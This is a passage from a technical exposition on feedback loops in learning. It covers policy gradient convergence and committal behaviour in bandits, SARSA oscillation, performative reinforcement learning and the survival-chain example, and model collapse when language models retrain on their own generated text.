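If the policy stayed fixed, the chance of five Bs in a row would be 8%. Because each B makes the next one more likely, the chance is 24% with policy gradient and 46% with natural policy gradient.

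The chance that the policy writes B in every future round is the product of B's probabilities over those rounds. Let x be the probability of writing something else in a given round. The product stays above zero only if the sum of x over all rounds is finite. With natural policy gradient, x falls by more than half each round, so the sum is finite, and the policy has a 45% chance of writing B in every round, starting with the first. If it does, it loses 0.2 of reward per round, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

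With ordinary policy gradient, the factor 1 − π(B) shrinks the update as B becomes more likely. After t Bs in a row, this factor is about 1/(1.2t). The sum of these values over t grows without limit, so the chance of writing B forever is zero. The chance of 1,000 Bs in a row is about 0.3%.

Both methods use updates that are correct on average over all the draws the policy might make. But a training run makes only one sequence of draws, and each draw changes the odds of the next.

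### How a baseline changes the odds

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, studied this feedback with a nearly identical bandit whose rewards are 1, 0.7 and 0. They asked whether subtracting a baseline does more than reduce the variance, or noise, of the updates. With natural policy gradient, the score of the drawn answer changes by η · (r − b)/π(a), so the baseline b also determines whether a draw makes its own answer more or less likely.

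The variance is quadratic in the baseline b, so baselines half a unit above and below the minimum-variance value give equally noisy updates. Chung and colleagues ran natural policy gradient 15 times with each of these baselines, starting from a policy that gave the best answer less than 1% probability. With the lower baseline, runs quickly settled on a single answer, in some cases the second-best one. With the higher baseline, every run reached the best answer, but more slowly. They call the behaviour with the lower baseline committal, because the policy repeats whatever it has just done.

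The minimum-variance baseline also led some runs to the wrong answer. It can lie below the second-best reward, and then drawing the second-best answer makes that answer more likely. Chung and colleagues prove that for this kind of bandit the minimum-variance baseline fails with positive probability at any learning rate. A baseline between the best and second-best rewards has noisier updates but succeeds with probability 1, because every draw raises the best answer relative to the others. However, choosing such a baseline requires knowing the two highest rewards in advance.

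A simpler test used two answers worth 1 and 0 and a fixed baseline of −1. As the learning rate increased, the share of 100 runs that ended at the wrong answer rose from 5% to 14% to 22%. The pattern also appeared in a small maze with goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1, where the best goal was in the furthest room. With the lowest baseline, the agent settled on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit.

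DeepSeek's baseline, the mean score of 16 answers to the same question, is close to a good one in some situations. If a group contains As and Bs but no C, the mean lies between 0.8 and 1, so the update favours A over B. Each C lowers the mean, which stays above 0.8 only if the group has more than four As per C. If all 16 answers are B, nothing changes. After the five Bs in the table, ordinary policy gradient leaves A with a probability of 4.2%, so about half of all groups of 16 would contain no A.

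### The committal rate

Mei and colleagues measure committal behaviour by how fast π(a) approaches 1 when an algorithm is forced to draw the same answer a in every round. The committal rate is the largest exponent α for which 1 − π(a) shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^α. It is 1 for ordinary softmax policy gradient. It is infinite for natural policy gradient, where 1 − π(a) shrinks exponentially, and for a third method that divides each gradient by its length.

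They prove that an algorithm can be certain to reach the best answer only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every worse answer. The limit is 1 because the sum of 1/t over all rounds is infinite, while the sum of 1/t^α is finite for any α above 1. If the rate for a bad answer is above 1, the algorithm can keep drawing that answer forever.

| Method | Exact gradients | Sampled gradients | Committal rate |
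|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax policy gradient | Reaches the best answer, shortfall like 1/t | Reaches the best answer | 1 |
| Natural policy gradient | Reaches it exponentially fast | Fails with positive probability | Infinite |
| Gradient divided by its length | Reaches it exponentially fast | Fails with positive probability | Infinite |

The two methods that are much faster with exact gradients are the ones that can fail with sampled ones. Mei and colleagues show that this trade-off is general. An algorithm that commits to the best answer no faster than to some worse one cannot be both guaranteed to succeed and faster than 1/t. To avoid the trade-off, an algorithm needs information that separates good answers from bad ones before it commits, such as Chung and colleagues' baseline.

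A committal rate of at most 1 does not guarantee that an algorithm learns. An algorithm that never changes its policy has a rate of zero and never learns. The same is true of natural policy gradient with a baseline above the highest reward. It makes every answer it draws less likely, so its policy never settles.

Another solution is to run the fast method several times and keep the best result. If one run fails half the time, seven independent runs all fail less than 1% of the time. Mei and colleagues suggest that this is why reinforcement learning in practice often needs several random seeds, since popular algorithms such as TRPO and PPO are based on natural policy gradient. The link is plausible but indirect, because these algorithms also limit the size of each update, which the theorems do not cover. The theorems also assume rewards without noise. A larger batch of fixed size does not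 remove the problem.

### Certain convergence, uncertain waiting time

Ordinary policy gradient meets the necessary condition, but this alone doesn't prove that it finds A when rewards are noisy. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proves that, with a small constant learning rate, the policy reaches the best answer with probability 1. It doesn't need a baseline, an exploration rule or a learning rate that shrinks over time. In the proof, the noise fades by itself because the updates become small whenever the policy is nearly certain of one answer.

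The follow-up *Small steps no more* (2025) extends the result to any constant learning rate, if rewards are bounded and no two answers have the same average reward. Its key step rules out a policy that eventually writes only B. Under such a policy, A and C would appear only finitely often, which requires their probabilities to have a finite sum over all rounds. The total change in every score would then be finite too. But finite scores keep the probabilities of A and C above some positive level, so their sum would be infinite. A second argument rules out a policy that alternates forever between worse answers. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) proves convergence for policies whose scores are linear functions of features of the answers, under extra assumptions and with a suitably chosen constant learning rate.

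These guarantees don't mean that the policy gets there soon. The pull towards A is proportional to A's probability. In the example, with exact gradients and a learning rate of 1, a policy that writes B and gives A a probability of one in a thousand needs about 2,500 updates to make A as likely as B again. At one in a million, it needs about 2.5 million. In 2023, Mei and colleagues proved that such plateaus can occur and that their length is inversely proportional to the starting probability of the best answer. They also saw long plateaus in simulations with ten answers when the best one started at 2% or 3%. Subtracting the average reward made these runs worse. When nearly every draw is the same mediocre answer, the average is close to that answer's reward, so the rare draw of the best answer is credited with only the small difference between the two rewards.

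A small learning rate prevents most of these accidents but slows training. The 2023 proof would allow a rate of about 0.0002 in the three-answer problem. At that rate, the policy would closely follow the exact-gradient path, and A would overtake B after about 360,000 sampled answers to this one prompt.

*Small steps no more* tested much larger learning rates on a four-answer problem, with ten runs of a million steps at each rate. At rates of 1 and 10, all runs converged quickly. At 100, one run was still far from the best reward at the end, and at 1,000, three were. Among the runs that converged, those at higher rates got closer to the best reward. So a run can look like a complete failure for any realistic number of steps and still be compatible with the theorem.

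Regret measures this loss better than eventual convergence does. In *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for bandits?*, Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025) found a sharp threshold in the learning rate for problems with two answers. If the learning rate is somewhat below the gap between the two average rewards, regret grows only like the logarithm of the number of rounds. Above the gap, it can grow like a power of that number. For a gap of 0.2 and a learning rate of 1, they construct a problem in which regret after T rounds grows almost as fast as T^0.8. Average regret per round then falls like T^(−0.2), so cutting it tenfold takes 100,000 times as many rounds. They also found an apparent flaw in the 2023 paper's proof that the shortfall is proportional to 1/t. The proof that the policy eventually converges is a separate result.

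With two answers, the expected update always moves the policy towards the better one, but with three or more, A and B can both gain at C's expense, and chance influences which of them gains faster. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) analyses this in continuous time. In a case where two answers are nearly equally good and all the others are much worse, the policy effectively picks one of the top two at random while the bad answers die out. Regret then grows in proportion to time over a very long horizon, unless the learning rate is as small as the square of the gap between the top two, which is 0.04 for a gap of 0.2 and 0.0001 for a gap of 0.01.

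The proof needs a number of answers that grows with the logarithm of the horizon, and Lattimore believes that three are not enough. But a language model has far more than three possible answers to any prompt. A companion paper, *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026), proves that in ordinary discrete rounds, regret grows only polylogarithmically if all answers start out equally likely and the learning rate is at most about the squared gap divided by a logarithmic factor. Setting such a rate requires knowing the gap, which is part of what the trainer hopes to learn.

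These theorems also assume that each answer has its own score, or at most that the scores are linear. A language model shares its parameters between prompts, so success with an A-like answer elsewhere could revive A here, and success with B-like answers could suppress it further. We can't tell from the bandit results which will happen.

### What each remedy does to the endpoint

To keep the policy from abandoning A, a trainer can force it to keep trying A or change the objective so that always writing B is no longer attractive. The table shows the result of each remedy in the three-answer problem when training fully succeeds.

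| Remedy | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% of answers chosen at random, permanently | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| Sampling from another policy, with importance weights | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Entropy bonus, τ = 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| KL penalty, τ = 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.91 |

Random exploration lowers reward for as long as it continues. A trainer can limit this loss of reward to training by using a separate sampling policy that explores to collect data, then deploying the trained policy without the exploration. The sampling policy might, for instance, follow the trained policy 90% of the time and choose at random otherwise, so that the probability of choosing A never falls below 3.3%. Importance weights divide each reward by the sampling policy's probability of choosing that answer.

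With these weights, natural policy gradient raises each score by η · r(a) per round on average, however rare the answer has become under the trained policy. A's score therefore rises by 0.2η more per round than B's on average. After t rounds this lead is proportional to t, while random deviations grow at most like √t/p, where p is the smallest probability that the sampling policy gives to any answer. The lead outgrows the deviations if t · p² grows without limit. Chung and colleagues prove that under this condition the trained policy converges in probability to the best answer for any bounded baseline. The trainer may therefore reduce exploration over time, as long as p shrinks more slowly than 1/√t.

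Spreading some of the samples over every answer works when there are three answers, but not when any text is a possible answer. Almost all texts are worthless, and spreading even 10% of the samples over all of them would give each a negligible chance of being sampled. Training a language model would require a sampling policy that is already concentrated roughly where the good answers are.

An entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading its probability and is equivalent to a KL penalty towards a uniform reference, so the policy ends up proportional to exp(reward/τ). The bonus keeps the policy from settling fully on B but also, as Chung and colleagues point out, from settling fully on A. In the example it looks better than the KL penalty because it doesn't depend on the reference model's preference for B, but with many answers it looks worse. If there were a million worthless answers like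 C, the entropy bonus at τ = 0.1 would give them 98% of the probability in total. Under the KL penalty, they would get less than 0.01% if they shared 30% of the reference's probability.

The KL penalty also strengthens the pull back towards an answer that has become too rare. If the policy writes B almost always and A once in a million times, A's advantage over B is 0.2 without a penalty. At τ = 0.1, the penalty adds the equivalent of about 1.15 in reward because A is so rare relative to the reference, which raises A's total advantage to 1.4, seven times as large. But a sampled update can apply that advantage only when the policy writes A, which happens once in a million draws. At τ = 0.001, the setting in DeepSeek's run, the endpoint is almost purely A, but the advantage is only 0.21, so the penalty hardly speeds up the escape from B.

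## Reinforcement learning when the environment reacts to the policy

The three-answer problem had a single state. In most tasks, a policy's actions also determine which states it visits next, which makes it harder to predict where training will settle, even if the environment never changes.

### Estimates that share a weight

SARSA is an on-policy algorithm from 1994, named after the data it uses: state, action, reward, next state, next action. For each state s and action a, it keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward if the agent takes that action and follows its current policy afterwards. After each step it moves Q(s, a) towards r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where r is the reward, γ is the discount factor, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally chooses at random. The estimates therefore determine the policy,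 which in turn determines the data used to update the estimates.

SARSA finds the optimal policy if every state-action pair has its own table entry and the random action choices fade out slowly enough. Large problems need estimates that share weights between pairs. The simplest are linear, meaning that each estimate is a weighted sum of features.

In a small example, an agent starts half of its attempts in room X and half in room Y, and takes one action per attempt. In X, going left gives a reward of 2 and going right gives 0. The only action in Y gives 3. The estimate for "left" has its own weight, but "right" and the action in Y share a weight w. Under a fixed policy, w settles at the average reward of the two room-action pairs that share it, weighted by how often the agent visits each.

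Suppose the agent goes left in X 95% of the time and explores by going right the other 5%. Then w settles at 3/1.05, or 2.86. This is more than 2, so "right" has the higher estimate and the agent switches. Once it goes right 95% of the time, w falls to 3/1.95, or 1.54, and the agent switches back. Each policy produces estimates that favor the other action. If the agent updates its policy after every attempt, with a shrinking learning rate, w approaches 2 and the agent keeps switching. It goes right about half the time and earns an average of 1 in X instead of 2.

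Policy iteration evaluates a policy fully, then switches to the actions with the highest values. If the values are exact, the switch never makes the policy worse. Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues (2025) note in *Reliable Critics* that this guarantee fails even with linear estimates, as it does here when the agent switches to going right.

Gordon proved in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* that the weights in linear SARSA may oscillate but cannot diverge if the policy changes only between trajectories. While the policy stays fixed, each update on average moves the weights towards the values that fit that policy. A finite problem has only finitely many such policies, so all these target values lie within some bounded region. When the weights are far enough outside it, updates on average move them back towards it, whichever policy is in use. In the example,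 the region runs from 1.54 to 2.86.

Gordon's bound on SARSA's weights does not apply to Q-learning, which updates towards the best next action instead of the one the agent takes, and whose weights can grow without limit. But Gordon concedes that the bound is too loose to suggest that SARSA's estimates are any good.

### Changing the policy gradually

The oscillation happens because a tiny change in w can change the policy completely. Perkins and Precup (2002) proved in *A Convergent Form of Approximate Policy Iteration* that if the policy keeps exploring and depends smoothly and weakly enough on the estimates, training converges to the same solution from any starting policy. *Convergence of SARSA with linear function approximation* (2023) notes that Perkins and Precup's version of SARSA changes the policy only after the weights have converged.

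A softmax policy responds smoothly. In room X, let the probability of going right be

p = 1 / (1 + exp((2 − w)/temperature))

At a high temperature, p changes little when w changes. With w = 3/(1 + p), a change in p changes w by at most 3 times as much. A change in w changes p by at most 1/(4 · temperature) times as much. Each round therefore multiplies the distance between two policies by at most 0.75/temperature, so training converges at any temperature above 0.75. At a temperature of 1, starting from p = 0, the agent goes right 73%, 43%, 52% and 49% of the time in successive rounds, and p approaches 50%. At a temperature of 0.1, p swings between about 1% and almost 100%.

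Like ρ < 1, this condition requires the strengths of the links in the loop to multiply to less than 1. The bank's ρ includes the sensitivity of its applicants, which the bank can't choose. In SARSA, the environment is fixed and the sensitive link is the agent's own rule for turning estimates into actions, which a developer can make less sensitive.

Weakening it can make the policy worse. In the example, p ends at 50% at every temperature that allows convergence, so the agent does no better in X than if it chose at random. Zhang, Tachet des Combes and Laroche (2022), in *On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation*, show that the problem is general. If the estimates lie between −1 and 1 and a softmax policy has a temperature of 10, neither of two actions can have a probability above 55%. In a robot-control experiment from 1994, the temperature fell from 0.05 to 0.01, far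 below what the convergence proofs require. Small enough rewards also restore convergence in Perkins and Precup's setting, but for a softmax policy, dividing all rewards by ten has the same effect as raising the temperature tenfold.

Zhang and colleagues prove that when the policy responds steeply to changes in the value estimates, a version of SARSA that keeps its weights within a fixed ball converges at a known rate to a region smaller than the ball. This does not guarantee that the policies in that region are good.

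### Rewards and transitions that react

Now let the environment change with the policy, as when a self-driving car changes how pedestrians behave. Mandal and colleagues write M(π) for the rewards and transitions that result from deploying policy π. Let V(π′, M(π)) be the expected discounted reward of policy π′ in that environment. The definitions then carry over from prediction, with reward in place of loss. A policy π is stable if

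V(π, M(π)) ≥ V(π′, M(π)) for every π′

A performative optimum π must instead do at least as well in M(π) as every π′ does in M(π′). In a fixed environment, M(π) and M(π′) are the same, so a policy is stable exactly when it is optimal.

In a reacting environment, the stable and optimal policies can differ even with one state. In an example by Mandal and colleagues, a policy takes action a with probability θ and action b otherwise, and the rewards are 1/2 − εθ for a and 1/2 + εθ for b. Whenever θ is above zero, b has the higher reward, so the only stable policy always takes b and gets 0.5 per step. The average reward is 1/2 + εθ(1 − 2θ), which is highest at θ = 1/4. With ε = 0.2, the optimal policy gets 0.525 per step. Taking the worse action a quarter of the time raises the reward for the better one, but refitting the policy doesn't account for this effect.

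Retraining may not reach a stable policy because total reward is linear in the policy's occupancy, meaning how often it visits each state-action pair. With a linear objective, retraining can cycle no matter how weakly the environment reacts to the policy.

Consider a navigation app that sends a share θ of its drivers along route 1 and the rest along route 2, where each route's reward falls by ε times the share of drivers on it. A refit sends everyone to the emptier route, so θ alternates between 0 and 1. If the app also pays a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared shares, the refit gives

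new θ = 1/2 − (ε/λ) · (old θ − 1/2)

This converges to an even split if ε/λ is below 1. With ε = 1, λ = 2 and a starting share of 1, the next shares are 0.25, 0.63, 0.44 and so on.

The main theorem of Mandal and colleagues extends this to any finite problem, with the same penalty on squared occupancies. It requires two sensitivities: moving the occupancy by one unit may change the rewards by at most ε_r and the transition probabilities by at most ε_p. Repeated retraining then converges to a stable point of the penalised objective if

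λ > 12 · S^1.5 · (2ε_r + 5S·ε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴

where S is the number of states. The proof is harder than the bank's because changing the transitions also changes which occupancies are possible. It therefore works with the dual problem, an equivalent formulation that does have curvature. A similar theorem covers taking a single gradient step after each deployment.

For the navigation app, with one state and γ = 0, the theorem requires λ above 24ε, although anything above ε is enough. The bound grows quickly with the size of the task. With 10 states, γ = 0.9, fixed transitions and ε_r = 0.01, λ has to exceed about 76,000, while the total discounted reward can't exceed 10. Training with λ that large would mainly spread the agent's visits evenly and almost ignore the reward. As in SARSA, the surest way to make the loop settle is to make the policy less sensitive to what it learns.

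### Whose visits count

In prediction problems, randomizing over models removed the need for any such condition. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, asks whether randomizing over policies does the same when actions affect later states. The answer depends on how one measures the gain from a deviation.

Suppose a policy π is in use and someone proposes π′. For each state s, let gain(s) be the extra reward from letting π′ choose the action in s and returning to π straight afterwards. By the same step-by-step replacement as in DAgger's proof,

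V(π′, M(π)) − V(π, M(π)) = 1/(1 − γ) · Σₛ (occupancy of s under π′) · gain(s)

where the occupancy is the one π′ would have in M(π). The global gap of a lottery is the largest average of this quantity, over the policies in the lottery, that any single replacement π′ can achieve. A lottery with no global gap is a stable mixture in the usual sense. The local gap is the same except that the weights are the occupancies of the policies now in use. For a single policy, the local gap is zero exactly when no small change improves it in the environment it has brought about, so this is a natural resting place for gradient methods.

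The difference between the local and global gaps matters even in a fixed environment. Suppose an agent can go left for a reward of 0.5, or go right into a room where one button gives a reward of 1 and another gives 0. Its policy goes left, and would press the worthless button if it entered the room. Going right is no improvement unless the policy also changes buttons, and changing buttons has no weight because the agent never enters the room, so the local gap is zero. With γ = 0.9, changing both choices earns 0.9 instead of 0.5, so the global gap is 0.4.

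Visiting every state regularly solves this problem for a single policy, because any replacement's weights are then at most a fixed multiple of the current ones. Regular visits are not enough for a lottery over policies in a reacting environment.

### The survival chain

Mandal proves this with an example that he credits an AI model, Fable 5, with generating. An agent has to survive H stages in a row, choosing action 1 or action 2 at each stage. If it survives them all, it earns a reward of 1 per step forever, and if it fails once, it earns nothing.

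The environment has two versions. In one, action 1 is always safe and action 2 fails with probability q. In the other, the reverse holds. Whichever policy the agent deploys, the environment takes the version in which that policy survives less often.

Take 10 stages and q = 20%. The table gives the chance of surviving the whole chain.

| Policy | Action 1 is safe | Action 2 is safe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
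| Always action 1 | 100% | 10.7% | 55.4% |
| Always action 2 | 10.7% | 100% | 55.4% |
| Coin flip at every stage | 34.9% | 34.9% | 34.9% |

No deployed policy can survive more than 34.9% of the time. If a policy takes action 1 with probability y at some stage, it passes that stage with probability 1 − q(1 − y) in one version of the environment and 1 − qy in the other. The product of these two probabilities is largest at y = 1/2, where it is 0.9². Over ten stages, the product of the two survival probabilities is therefore at most 0.349², so the smaller one is at most 0.349. The environment always responds with the version in which the policy is less likely to survive.

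Any lottery over policies leads to the version where action 1 is safe on some share of its draws, and to the other version on the rest. In the resulting mix of environments, the survival rates of "always action 1" and "always action 2" average 55.4%, so at least one of them survives at least that often. The policies in the lottery survive at most 34.9% of the time. The global gap is therefore at least 20.5 percentage points of survival for every lottery. With γ = 0.99, this is a loss of about 18.5 in discounted return, out of a possible 90.

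The local gap can be arbitrarily small. Suppose we draw with equal probability between a policy that leans very slightly towards action 1 and one that leans very slightly towards action 2. The lean is needed because without it the environment would stay in one version. At any stage, action 1 succeeds 100% of the time in half the draws and 80% in the other half, which averages 90%. The same is true of action 2. Changing the policy at a single stage therefore gains very little, and the local gap is the sum of these single-stage gains.

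But ten such changes together raise the average survival rate from 34.9% to 55.4%. An agent that always takes action 1 is certain to reach the tenth stage if action 1 is safe, but has only a 13% chance if it isn't, so action 1 is safe in 88% of the runs that get there. The lottery's own policies reach the tenth stage in 39% of runs in either version, so their visits carry no information about which action is safe. Committing to one action is better only under the pattern of visits that a committed policy would produce, and an agent that learns from its own visits never sees that pattern. With a single stage, the deviation has no later visits to change, so the two measures agree.

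A lottery can also have a local gap of zero and a large global gap when the environment doesn't react to the policy. Mandal shows this with a game that has fixed rules and a second player who chooses which action is safe. Unlike the reacting chain, this example doesn't rule out that some other lottery is globally stable.

### What a learner can guarantee

Reaching local stability takes no assumption about the environment at all. The method is Hedge, a standard no-regret algorithm, run separately in each state. After each deployment it sets

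new π(a | s) proportional to π(a | s) · exp(η · w(s) · Q(s, a))

where w(s) is the occupancy of s under the current policy and Q(s, a) is the value of action a in the current environment. After T deployments, the lottery over all the policies so far has a local gap of at most

1/(1 − γ)² · √( S · ln A / 2T )

with S states and A actions. The proof adds up the regret over all states, which works because the weights w(s) are the same ones that the local gap uses. With 10 states, 2 actions and γ = 0.9, bringing the gap down to 1 out of a possible 10 takes up to about 35,000 deployments. If the learner has to estimate w and Q from samples, it also needs to restart the environment in states it has visited and try each action there.

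For the global gap, Mandal drops w(s) from the update, which leaves essentially the exact form of natural policy gradient. The learner must then know the values in every state, including those that the policy never visits. The guarantee also requires that the transition probabilities stay within a distance b of some fixed reference, however abruptly they move within that range. The gap is at most

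1/(1 − γ)² · √( ln A / 2T ) + γb/(1 − γ)³

The second term is a floor that further training does not lower. It comes from the replacement's own visits, which change from round to round because the transitions do. If only the rewards react, b is zero and the floor disappears. This is the case for a language model writing a single answer, because choosing a word adds that word to the text regardless of the policy. But the method would need values for every partial text, most of which the model never writes.

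When transitions react to the policy, the floor quickly becomes useless as b grows. At γ = 0.9 it equals 900b, and no policy can earn more than 10, so the floor is informative only when b is below about 0.011.

Mandal argues that a gap proportional to b is unavoidable, based on a lower bound for a problem with one decision and K actions. Every action succeeds half the time except one hidden action, whose success rate is b/2 higher if the policy gives it a probability below one half and b/2 lower otherwise. Any algorithm that uses at most K/(24b²) trajectories leaves an expected gap of at least γb/(8(1 − γ)) for some choice of the hidden action. With 20 actions, b = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this bound is about 0.011 and applies for up to about 8,300 trajectories.

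The limit on trajectories weakens the conclusion. In this example, a lottery has almost no gap if it is equally likely to give the hidden action a probability slightly below one half or slightly above it. A learner with enough data can find the hidden action and build that lottery, so the example shows how much data the search needs, not that a gap must remain.

In the survival chain, no amount of data removes the gap, but for small b it grows only as b². With b = 0.01, γ = 0.9 and 10 stages, the gap is about 0.004, compared with an upper bound of 9. The true worst case could lie anywhere between these values. It is also unknown whether one algorithm can achieve both the local and the global guarantee.

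### Aiming at the performative optimum

*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* gives an algorithm that accounts for the environment's reaction. It deploys pairs of slightly different policies and estimates the slope of V(π, M(π)) from the difference in their rewards after the environment has reacted to each. It then moves part of the way towards the policy with the highest value predicted from this slope. In the example with two actions, where the only stable policy always takes b, the algorithm would head towards taking action a 25% of the time.

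Following a slope leads to the optimum only if the slope is zero nowhere else. The paper proves this for an objective with an entropy bonus of weight λ, under four assumptions:

- Small changes in the policy cause only small changes in the rewards and transitions.
- The rate at which they change is itself smooth.
- Every policy visits every state at least a share D of the time.
- The entropy bonus outweighs the environment's reaction.

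The survival chain violates the first assumption because its environment jumps from one version to the other. The room with two buttons violates the third assumption because a policy that goes left never enters the room.

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. With 10 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9, D = 5%, fixed transitions and rewards that react linearly with a sensitivity of 0.01, the proof requires an entropy weight λ of at least 6,400. The entropy bonus could then reach about 8,900 per step, while the reward is at most 1. If transitions react too, increasing λ helps only up to a point, because the entropy the policy can collect also depends on the transitions. In this example, the sensitivity of the transitions would have to stay below about 2 × 10⁻⁷. If the bonus is too weak, a policy with zero gradient may fall short of the optimum by an amount that grows with the size of the violation.

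These are worst-case constants, and in the paper's experiments the algorithm was better at finding the optimum than the retraining methods. But to estimate each slope, it has to deploy policies it won't keep, which is easy in a simulator and much less so with real users.

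## Language models retrained on their own text

Developers train language models on web text, some of which earlier models wrote, so a new model learns partly from its predecessors' output even if nobody planned to train it on-policy. This loop is simpler than the reacting environments of the last section because the model influences the data only through the text it adds. The idealised form of the loop has an exact solution.

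### Mixing real and generated text

Hardt treats this loop as another case of his stable-signal principle, with real text as the signal. Suppose a share s of each round's training text comes from the latest model and the rest is new real text. Let Pₜ be the model's probabilities for the next word after t rounds, given the text so far, and let P* be the probabilities in real text. Language models learn by minimising cross-entropy, the average of −log of the probability they gave to the word that actually came next. With unlimited data and a fully flexible model, this loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the training text, so

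Pₜ₊₁ = (1 − s) · P* + s · Pₜ

Subtracting P* from both sides shows that each round multiplies the distance to real text by s:

Pₜ − P* = sᵗ · (P₀ − P*)

Suppose a certain word comes next 30% of the time in real text, but the first model gives it a probability of 50%. If 90% of each new model's training text comes from the previous model (s = 0.9), the next model gives it 48%. After 20 rounds the probability is 32.4%, because about 12% (0.9²⁰) of the original error remains. With s = 1, the model's probabilities never change, whether they are right or wrong.

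The share s plays the same role as ρ in the bank example, since two models that differ by some distance produce training sets that differ by s times that distance. The share of real text can shrink over time and the error will still go to zero, as long as the shares add up to infinity. If they are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, 1/(t + 1) of the initial error remains after t rounds. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its initial value.

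The shares must also hold for each kind of text. If new real text covers the news but not medicine, s is 1 for medical text, and the model's medical errors persist however much real news the developer collects.

Here the stable point is the real distribution, and the performative optimum is a much worse language model. Suppose only two words can come next, and the first has a real probability of 70%. With s = 0.9, retraining converges to a model that gives the first word 70%, with a loss of 0.61. The lowest performative risk, 0.19, comes from a model that gives it 99.3%. As with the coin, an overconfident model makes its own data easier to predict, and retraining doesn't account for that effect.

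### Keeping all the old text

Developers rarely throw text away. Suppose that each round's batch joins a pool with all the earlier ones, and that the next model trains on the whole pool. The current model already matches the pool, so adding its text changes nothing. Only the new real text moves the model, and its share of the pool keeps falling. Hardt shows that each round multiplies the distance by

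1 − (new real text / size of the pool after the round)

If every batch has the same size, including the first, and is 10% real, the factors are 1 − 0.1/2, 1 − 0.1/3 and so on, and their product falls roughly as t^(−0.1). This is the recursion for DAgger's pooled data, with s = 0.9 in place of ρ.

| Rounds | Error left, training on the latest batch | Error left, training on all text so far |
|---|---|---|
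| 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.52 |

Halving the error takes 7 rounds with the latest batch and about 1,500 with the pool. Reducing the error to 0.12 would take more than two billion rounds with the pool.

### Why finite samples lose rare outputs

These formulas assume unlimited text. With a finite sample, a model that trains only on its own output does change. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, consider a model that reproduces the frequencies in its training set exactly. If an output has probability q and the model writes M texts, the chance that none of them contains it is (1 − q)^M. (The paper prints 1 − q, which is correct only for a single text.) If q is 1 in 10,000 and the model writes 10,000 texts, this chance is about 37%. When the output is missing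 from the sample, the next model gives it a probability of zero, and no later model produces it.

Each output's expected probability stays the same from round to round, because its random gains and losses balance on average. But an output whose probability reaches zero never returns, so the number of different outputs can never rise. Shumailov and colleagues show that the model eventually produces only one output. The chance that a given output is the one that remains equals its original probability.

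Common outputs last much longer than rare ones. If two outputs start with a probability of 50% each, the chance that two random texts differ is multiplied by 1 − 1/M each round on average. It therefore halves after about 0.69 · M rounds, or 6,900 rounds for M = 10,000.

A similar theorem covers a model that repeatedly fits a bell curve to its own samples. The curve's variance goes to zero with probability 1, although the expected variance never changes. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and the product of many such factors typically shrinks. The mean also drifts, and its expected squared distance from the starting point grows without limit.

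### Model collapse and the reply to it

Shumailov and colleagues call this degeneration model collapse. They tested it on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, with text from Wikipedia. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real text lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. The model was then given real passages of 64 tokens and generated the next 64 for each, which produced an artificial data set of the same size. They trained the next generation on this data set and repeated the process for nine generations, with five runs in all.

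Without any of the original text, perplexity on real test data rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, the degradation was only minor. The first setting used five passes over the data and the second used ten, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the original text.

Nine generations are far too few for sampling noise to remove common words, so other errors must have contributed. Shumailov and colleagues name two: a model too simple to represent the data and a training procedure that doesn't find the best fit. A third comes from their use of beam search, which looks for the most likely continuations instead of sampling from the model's probabilities. The artificial data therefore contained too much typical text from the first generation on. Later generations did produce more text to which the original model assigned high probability,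 along with a growing tail of text it would almost never have generated.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* According to Hardt, they argue that pipelines in practice add new text to what they already have, and that retaining the original real text can keep the loop stable.

The recursion shows why keeping the old text helps. Suppose the first model trains on M real texts, and each later round adds M generated texts to the same pool. The second batch is half of the pool when it is added, the third batch is a third, and so on, so the noise from each batch is scaled down by that fraction. The total variance is then at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64, times the variance of the first model. But if each model's text is off by an amount e in the same direction, for instance because of beam search, the errors add up to e · (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4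 + …), which grows without limit.

| Training text in each round | Variance from sampling, relative to the first model | Shift from a systematic error e |
|---|---|---|
| Latest model's text only | 21 after 20 rounds, and growing | 20e after 20 rounds, and growing |
| The same with 10% new real text | At most 5.3 | At most 9e |
| All text so far, with real text only at the start | At most 1.64 | 2.6e after 20 rounds, growing like ln t |

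Keeping all the text in the training pool works very well against random errors but only slows the growth of systematic ones. Adding new real text limits both, but systematic errors can still grow large when 90% of the text comes from the model. The pool also preserves the first model's error, as the 0.77 after 20 rounds shows.

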